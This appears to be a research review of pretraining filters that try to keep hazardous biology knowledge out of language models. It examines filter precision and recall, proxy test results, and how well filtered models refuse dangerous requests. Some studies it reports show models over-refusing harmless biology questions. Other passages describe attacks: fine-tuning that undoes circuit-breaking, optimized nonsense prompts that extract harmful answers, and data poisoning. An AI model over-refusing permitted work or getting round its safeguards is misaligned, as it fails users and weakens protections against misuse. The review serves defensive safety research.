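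The 44.0% precision is also a poor guide to the blocklist's precision on the corpus. The blocklist wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless test documents, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the corpus, where most pages have nothing to do with biology.

The Llama labels give a better estimate of the blocklist's precision. Llama classified about 75,000 flagged web pages and labelled about 8,500 of them (11%) hazardous. If those pages are a fair sample, the blocklist's precision on the web is about 11%, and about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents it removed were harmless. The true precision could be lower, because Llama was instructed to label borderline text as hazardous.

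O'Brien and colleagues read some of the removed documents and concluded that false alarms were probably common, though they didn't measure precision on the corpus. Even the two-stage filter removed a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

### What the filtered models knew

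The researchers trained an unfiltered model and four filtered ones, using either the blocklist alone or both stages in each part of training. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Multiple choice" and "fill-in" are the two versions of the WMDP biology test that the researchers designed to reduce guessing, and lower scores on these are better. "General knowledge" is the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

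| First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens | Multiple choice | Fill-in | Proxy average | MMLU | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
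| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filter lowered average proxy knowledge by about 9 or 10 points, far more than the filters differed from one another. The average was 29.9 with the blocklist alone and 30.5 with both stages throughout, a difference of 0.6 points.

That difference is too small to mean much. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and different parts of the paper give the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score as 43.0%, 43.2% and 43.6%, a spread of about 0.6 points. The two proxy tests also rank the filters in nearly opposite orders. Using the blocklist first and both stages at the end gave the lowest multiple-choice score but the highest fill-in score. If one filter were better at removing the knowledge, the two tests should mostly rank the filters in the same order.

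The gain in general knowledge is also doubtful. The model trained with both filter stages throughout averaged 57.4%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model, but much of the difference comes from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. The unfiltered model scores 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.9% in another part of the paper. With the second set of scores, its general average would be 57.3%, which would reduce the gain to 0.1 percentage points.

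Averaged across pairs of models, using the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens instead of the blocklist alone raised MMLU by about 1.2 points and left proxy knowledge almost unchanged. The blocklist's false alarms may have slightly reduced the model's academic knowledge, and the classifier may have restored it. Some of the gain may also come from the extra scientific documents that the researchers added to replace removed ones.

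False alarms seem to have done little harm here. The blocklist alone removed nearly twice as many documents from the last part of training as the two-stage filter did, and probably about 30 million harmless ones from the first part, but the model's general knowledge scores fell by at most a point or two. This is probably because most false alarms were about topics, such as oil prices, that the model could learn about from other documents. O'Brien and colleagues say the results made them think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

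### Why the multiple-choice and fill-in scores disagree

All four filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the fill-in test. On multiple choice, they scored 34% to 37%, keeping roughly half to two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. A developer who ran only one of these tests could conclude either that the knowledge was gone or that much of it was still there, depending on which test they chose.

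Part of the difference is that a multiple-choice test shows the model all the options, so it can use clues in their wording. In the original WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy. To find questions that could be answered from such clues, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options. All three picked the correct answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers removed those questions, leaving 868.

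This didn't remove all the clues, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models guessed wrong. The published totals imply that the three models would have scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining questions without reading them, so the filtered models' 34% to 37% is not far above what a good guesser could get. The three models are more capable than the filtered ones and may be better at guessing, so this doesn't prove that the filtered models knew nothing.

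In the fill-in version, the model is given only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. This prevents the model from comparing the options, but it also makes the test harder. Llama 3.1 8B, a capable open model, scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions and only 46.3% on the fill-in ones. A model with a little knowledge could therefore score at chance on the fill-in test and still be able to rule out a wrong option when the options are listed.

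The researchers also checked whether filtering had only made the model less familiar with exam questions. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on the proxy test, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points. So the filtered model seems to score lower because it lacks knowledge.

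### The untested lighter filter

The number of false alarms varied a lot across these experiments, but the number of misses probably varied much less. Both the blocklist and the classifier's very low threshold tend to remove anything suspicious, so the results can't show how many misses a filter could make before they affect the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model that might help answer this question. Their "extra weak" filter uses the same two stages but raises the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. It removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of those in the last part of training. They released the model, but their paper gives no test results for it.

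If this model's proxy knowledge were as low as the others', a developer could get the same protection while removing about a ninth as much of the main corpus as the blocklist does. If it were much higher, that would suggest that the classifier was clearing documents that mattered, and would show that the low threshold was important for keeping that knowledge low, despite its many false alarms. Anyone can download the model and run the two proxy tests on it, which would take very little compute compared with training another model.

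### Adding errors to a medical filter

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests the effect of filter misses more directly, using medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

They first labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. A second language model described each feature, and the researchers selected about 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train the small, low-compute classifiers that filtered the corpus.

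They tried two ways of filtering tokens. The first leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, as Wang and colleagues did with toxic words. The second replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model neither reads it nor is trained to predict it. For comparison, a document filter removed whole pages.

To compare the methods, the researchers varied the threshold so that each method removed between 3% and 50% of the corpus's tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus. When the methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less.

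To find out how much a classifier's mistakes matter, they randomly reversed some of its labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out. If the classifier has accuracy a and the researchers reverse a share r of its labels, the final error rate is

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The study's best classifier agreed with the original labels 89% of the time, an error rate of 11%. After 5% of its labels are reversed, the correct labels are those that were right and stayed right (0.89 × 0.95) and those that were wrong and were corrected by the reversal (0.11 × 0.05). Together these make up about 85% of all labels, so the error rate rises to about 15%.

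The filter lost effectiveness quickly as errors rose from this starting point, then more slowly as they kept rising. The model therefore seems to learn the most from the first medical text that gets through. This makes sense if a few examples are enough to learn common medical terms and how they fit together.

The researchers then found that they could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold. This removes more of everything, but a larger share of the medical text than of the harmless text. With enough compute, a large model can still learn other subjects well from what remains, though very strict filters make models worse in all areas. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar choice when they set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105 and accepted the extra false alarms.

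Poor labels also did less damage to token classifiers than to document classifiers. In one test, the researchers used a weak classifier to label text and trained a stronger one on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one when they classified tokens, but less accurate when they classified whole documents. Token classifiers' tolerance of poor labels could be useful for weapons filtering, where expert labels are expensive.

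Token filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. A developer who improves a filter halfway through a training run will therefore probably end up with a model that has more weapons knowledge than if the better filter had run from the start.

Random errors are only a rough model of real ones, because a real classifier tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. The ModernBERT classifier was trained only on English text, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect caused false alarms on translation exercises. A filter could similarly miss nearly everything about one technique because authors describe it in unusual terms. The model could then learn that technique in full, even if the filter's overall error rate were very low. Random errors at the same rate would spread the missed text across every topic, so the damage could be quite different.

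### Missing 1% of the Spanish in a bilingual model

*Beyond Data Filtering* also tests imperfect labels, but on a subject that is very easy to measure. Its researchers trained 64-million-parameter models on simple children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could choose exactly what share of the Spanish text the filter would miss.

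The model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. A filter that caught 99% of them, which is excellent recall by most standards, still left a model that was clearly better at Spanish than one trained with a perfect filter. The corpus had about 720 million Spanish tokens, so the 1% that got through was about 7 million.

A language may be unusually hard to filter out. Any Spanish story teaches much of the same grammar and vocabulary, so a model can learn a lot from a small sample. Weapons knowledge includes many separate facts, and a paper the filter misses on one subject might reveal little about another. The experiment shows that high recall can be inadequate, but not what recall a weapons filter would need.

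The study mainly tested whether confining an unwanted subject to removable parameters works better when some text on that subject goes unflagged. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer for Spanish, and flagged text could change only their parameters. Unflagged Spanish text could change any parameter, but it mostly changed the reserved ones because the model already used them for Spanish.

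The researchers measured leakage as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same level of Spanish, divided by the amount the classifier missed. When the classifier missed 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, the model learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

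The paper also tested combinations of misses and false alarms. Unless recall was perfect, its method generally removed more of the models' Spanish ability than filtering did, but it also made their English somewhat worse. A developer with a nearly perfect classifier might reasonably prefer simple filtering.

The study's Wikipedia experiment treated biology as the unwanted subject and used models with 254 million parameters. The table shows how much less training compute an unfiltered model would need to match each method's loss. A figure of 95% means it would need only 5% of the compute. A high figure is good for biology and bad for every other subject. A negative figure means the model did better on that subject than the unfiltered one, because more of its training covered it.

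| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Remove related sciences too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the related sciences barely reduced the model's knowledge of biology any further, but it greatly reduced its knowledge of those sciences. These results are averages of three runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this field. In the blocklist experiments, by contrast, removing millions of unrelated web pages did very little harm to O'Brien and colleagues' models. So the number of false alarms matters less than whether the model could have learned the same things from the remaining data.

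### Do larger models need better filters?

The two studies seem to disagree about how model size affects filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. At 1.8 billion parameters, it reports a compute slowdown of 7,000-fold for token filtering and about 30-fold for document filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that larger models will need more accurate classifiers because they can learn from fewer examples.

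The slowdown compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the smaller amount that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Both kinds of model improve with more compute. Suppose that loss on medical text follows

unfiltered loss = A × C^(−α)

filtered loss = B × C^(−β)

where C is the training compute and A, B, α and β are constants. Write C′ for the compute that an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one. Setting the two losses equal gives

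slowdown = C / C′ = (B / A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The researchers found that filtered models improve more slowly on medical text, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown grows with compute. But the filtered model still gets better at medicine as long as β is above zero. With invented values of α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, using 100 times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by 10 and reduce the filtered model's loss by 21%, compared with 37% for the unfiltered model.

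Filtering can therefore become more effective by this measure even as the filtered model learns more about the forbidden subject. For weapons, how much the model knows is at least as important as how far it lags behind unfiltered models, because a developer would want to know whether it can help someone cause harm.

The growth of the slowdown with model size is better supported than the exact figure of 7,000. By the usual rule for efficient training, compute grows with the square of a model's size, so the largest model in the series used about 900 times as much as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 20 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the series, so the researchers must have extended their trend line.

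The difference between document and token filtering is smaller in practical tests of the same 1.8-billion-parameter models. Models trained with either filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, though token filtering did more damage when the models had to write answers to common health questions. A 30-fold slowdown was thus already enough to make a small model fail the exams.

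The evidence that larger models need better filters is mostly indirect. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on data poisoning, in which attackers add malicious documents to a model's training data to teach it a bad behavior. The number of documents they need stays roughly constant as models grow. But attackers write those documents to teach one behavior, whereas the papers a weapons filter misses may each contain different facts. The study's own leakage measurements cover only models with 8 million to 64 million parameters and concern the reserved-parameter method, which leaked less in larger models.

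Roland and colleagues also found that filtered models fell further behind as they grew, but they tested models only up to 5 billion parameters and used nearly perfect labels. Their result doesn't show what happens in far larger models when a filter misses some hazardous text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that the trend could reverse, with very capable models learning dangerous skills from the few examples that get through. In their August 2026 review, Casper and colleagues still say it is unclear whether larger and more efficient learners need more extensive filtering.

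### When document-level error predicts the model's knowledge

A model learns from the documents a filter misses, so their number matters as well as the filter's recall. O'Brien and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of that number. If 11% of the 34.5 million flagged documents were hazardous, the blocklist correctly removed about 3.8 million. If its 98.2% recall also held on the web, it missed about 70,000. Their models still scored near chance on the fill-in test, so a model of that size may be able to train on tens of thousands of hazardous documents without learning much that the test can detect.

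Suppose a developer uses the same blocklist on a corpus 30 times as large, with the same share of hazardous text. Recall and precision stay the same, but the filter now misses about 2 million documents. Many of them might repeat each other, but the model has many more chances to learn a rare fact, and a larger model would probably learn more from each document. So a recall that was good enough for a research model could be inadequate for a commercial one.

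Document-level scores were a fair guide to the medical classifiers, which were similar to each other, removed the same amount of text and were tested on realistic documents. The scores are much less useful for comparing a blocklist with a two-stage filter, because most of the difference in precision may come from pages that hardly affect the model's test results.

A developer could learn more from the same labelling budget by having experts look for hazardous text in a sample of documents that the filter kept, especially scientific ones. Labelling only flagged documents, as in the Llama sample, can measure precision but can't reveal misses. Because a random sample would need to be very large to catch rare hazards, it would make sense to concentrate on documents that narrowly passed and on sources where dangerous details are most likely to appear. Measuring how much the model learns from each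 missed document would still require training a model.

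## Whether models filtered for hazardous knowledge still recognize hazardous requests

Tests of weapons filters have so far measured models' knowledge. Developers also want models to refuse dangerous requests, and filtering could make that harder. Toxicity filters made models worse at detecting toxic text. If weapons filters have the same effect, a filtered model could have less knowledge of pathogens but also fail to recognize dangerous questions about them.

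Recalling hazardous facts from training, using facts supplied in the prompt, and recognizing that a request calls for refusal are separate abilities. How much a failure to recognize such requests matters depends on the other two. A filtered model that can't recall the facts will mostly give wrong answers when it fails to refuse, but it could give a correct one if the user pastes in a technical paper.

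### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model that lacks the facts and doesn't refuse may give a wrong answer, as the medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* show. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a chat model that had never trained to predict medical tokens answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute. The answer is badly wrong as medical advice, but it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

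Some wrong answers are more worrying because they can still contain actionable details. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model after unlearning, which is post-training that tries to erase knowledge. The model refused only 0.4% of open-ended WMDP biology questions and got 91.2% wrong. But in 13.8% of its responses, at least one of three AI judges found actionable details such as procedures or quantities. On 142 questions whose correct answers would be actionable, the figure was 38.7%, compared with 8.5% for a model that Lee and colleagues had trained to refuse. Some of those details may have been wrong. Unlearning also often leaves knowledge behind, so a model that never saw the material might reveal less. Even so, it seems safer for a model to refuse than to guess.

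### Answering from a supplied paper

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information given in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the papers behind their blocklist. Each question was meant to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, hard for a non-expert without it, and trivial for anyone with it. The models answered the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

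The filtered models did well on the open-book test. This makes sense, because a model can learn from text on any subject how to find an answer in a passage.

The test mostly measures the ability to look things up, since the researchers wanted questions that were trivial to answer with the abstract. It provides little evidence about harder work, such as combining several papers or working out why an experiment failed, where a filtered model's missing background knowledge might limit it. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model may add only limited help.

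Circuit-breaking is a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text while preserving it on harmless text. It kept filtered models from answering most open-book questions, in which the prompt contains the answer. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking in an unfiltered model, and no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with open-book questions.

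A company that keeps its model's weights private could use the open-book result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest putting dual-use papers in a database that the model can consult only when serving trusted users.

### Removing harmful text can weaken refusals

*Safety Pretraining* provides the most direct evidence that filtering can make refusals less reliable. Its model pretrained only on the safest web pages became less safe than the standard model after fine-tuning on mathematics. The researchers also tested models pretrained on those pages plus synthetic text based on riskier pages.

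The table shows how often each model complied with harmful prompts from standard collections after the mathematics fine-tuning. Each row from the third onward adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Plus moderately risky pages, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on the most harmful pages | 25.1% |
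| Plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

For the best model in the study, the researchers also put a warning tag inside harmful passages throughout pretraining, and the model complied about 8% of the time. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, the figure was about 30%.

They conclude that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But only the first two rows isolate the effect of filtering, and they differ by just five points. The later gains are much larger, but those models were also trained on explicit refusals and moral lessons, so it's hard to know how much came from a better understanding of harm. The filter was also far broader than a weapons filter; its risk categories ranged from terrorism to financial advice.

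A compliance rate is an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Sam and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text using activations from a model's last layer. The earlier the synthetic safety data was introduced in pretraining, the better the probes worked. This effect was small without warning tags and larger with them.

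That suggests exposure to labelled harmful material helps a model represent harm. But Sam and colleagues also attacked their models with nonsense text that an algorithm had optimized to get harmful answers. With ordinary sampling, the model pretrained only on safe text was about as vulnerable to this attack as the others.

### Does filtering suit knowledge better than tendencies?

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these results with their own success at filtering biology by distinguishing tendencies from knowledge. They suspect that harmful examples can help a model only with tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests.

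In an appendix, they tested the part about tendencies on two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of which was trained on filtered text. They fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately put such examples in the prompt. GPT-4o then judged whether the models' responses to 250 other harmful requests tried to comply and whether they succeeded.

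The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit-breaking protected the models well, so post-training could address their weakness.

This result fits the hypothesis, but it isn't directly comparable to the biology experiments. The models were a quarter of the size, the filter was different, and the researchers measured compliance instead of knowledge. Their biology models had no formal instruction tuning, so those experiments can't show whether filtering weapons knowledge makes refusals worse.

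The effects of harmless fine-tuning are better evidence. Training on Wikipedia text left the filtered biology models' proxy knowledge unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, models that had refused nearly everything complied with about 40% of harmful requests after training on mathematics problems. Unrelated training can easily weaken a habit of refusing, but it won't supply missing facts about virology.

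Relearning experiments also support the view that missing knowledge is harder to restore, although the difference depends heavily on the kind of filter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with medical tokens replaced by blanks needed 13 times as much text as models that had undergone unlearning, while models trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Glarou and Jaggi alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, relearning then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

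In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe images after training only on pictures that a safety classifier had passed. The rate was 23.1% for a model trained on filtered web images. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe whole. Filtering may work better for weapons knowledge, because many steps in making a weapon probably require rare facts, while a violent picture doesn't. But a weapons filter might have the same problem with steps that someone could work out from ordinary science.

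Toxicity is partly a manner of speaking, but recognizing it also takes knowledge, since a reader may need to know a stereotype or a coded phrase to see why a sentence is hostile. The distinction between facts and tendencies explains why a filter can stop a model from answering weapons questions, but it doesn't tell us whether the model can still recognize them.

### Teaching refusals about a missing subject

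*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* has the closest test of this for a scientific subject. The researchers fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary instructions normally. They fine-tuned each model three times, with different random seeds, and tested it on new questions of both kinds.

The model that saw blanks in place of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The model that read medical tokens but was not trained to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did worst. It refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to distinguish them.

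The document-filtered model did better in a second version of the test, where models produced a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, and it lagged only slightly behind the unfiltered model. Its poor result in the first version is still a concern because Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. both filtered whole documents.

The researchers think refusal training is easy here because the model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. In support of this, linear probes identified medical tokens nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models grew. Toxic writing is different because it mostly uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts. Familiar vocabulary could also explain the trouble with document filtering, though the researchers didn't test this. Most documents in the corpus contained at least a few medical tokens, so a model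 trained on the remaining documents would still have seen much of the vocabulary.

They contrast their result with earlier findings that models trained on less undesired text are harder to teach to refuse correctly, citing Longpre and colleagues and the Harvard study that added 4chan posts. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Longpre and colleagues measured toxicity detection and the Harvard researchers mainly measured toxic output after steering. *Safety Pretraining* did measure refusals, but its filtered model did worse only after unrelated fine-tuning, and the medical experiment included no such fine-tuning.

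### Telling dangerous biology from ordinary biology

A model that refuses every medical question only has to recognize that a question is about medicine. Developers who filter out weapons knowledge usually want the model to make a harder distinction, such as explaining how vaccines work but refusing to help make a virus spread more easily. Both requests may fall within the subject that the filter removed.

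Filtered models may be bad at such distinctions. The medical experiment also included probes trained to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The probes did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, even though token filtering was the best kind of filtering for teaching a blanket refusal. The models had only 61 million parameters, and larger ones might do better.

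Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with ordinary pretraining. They measured how selectively a model refuses:

selectivity = 1 − (share of benign questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

A model's selectivity is 0 if it refuses hazardous and harmless questions equally often, and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. After ordinary refusal training, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 94.7% of open-ended WMDP biology questions and 48.2% of MMLU virology questions, for a selectivity of about 0.49. Another version was trained to refuse the same hazardous questions but also to predict the answers after a special token that users can't activate. It refused 87.9% of the WMDP questions and 30.1% of the MMLU questions, for a selectivity of about 0.66.

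To test whether knowledge caused the improvement, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in this training from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is decent evidence that knowledge of a subject helps a model refuse precisely. But the less knowledgeable models had trained on wrong answers, which differs from never training on the subject, and all the models had already learned a lot of virology.

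*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a comparable result for separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples reduced hazardous output equally well, but the one without biomedical pretraining caused a large drop in accuracy on ordinary biology questions. In these cases, less knowledge led to too many refusals.

A filtered model seems more likely to miss a hazard when the request looks harmless. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests AI agents on biology tasks in which the hazard may lie in a genetic sequence or a metabolic pathway instead of the wording. Agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed. A model with little knowledge of biology would probably miss more of them, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

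Even unfiltered models can be very poor at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) found false-positive rates of 83% to 87% on harmless biology for two small open models, Qwen and Phi-3. An experiment on models like these could find no loss from filtering because they were already so poor at the task without it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave the same refusal training to a weapons-filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds of model, so other researchers could make this comparison without repeating the pretraining. The tests would need to include openly dangerous requests, dangerous requests that look routine, and harmless biology questions, each with and without a relevant paper in the prompt. They would also be worth repeating after harmless fine-tuning, since the difference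 in *Safety Pretraining* appeared at that stage.

A developer can use a separate classifier trained on biology to recognize some of the hazardous requests. The better classifier in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* wrongly blocked only 1.0% of 300 harmless protein requests and lowered accuracy on biology questions by at most 0.8 percentage points. This works only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.
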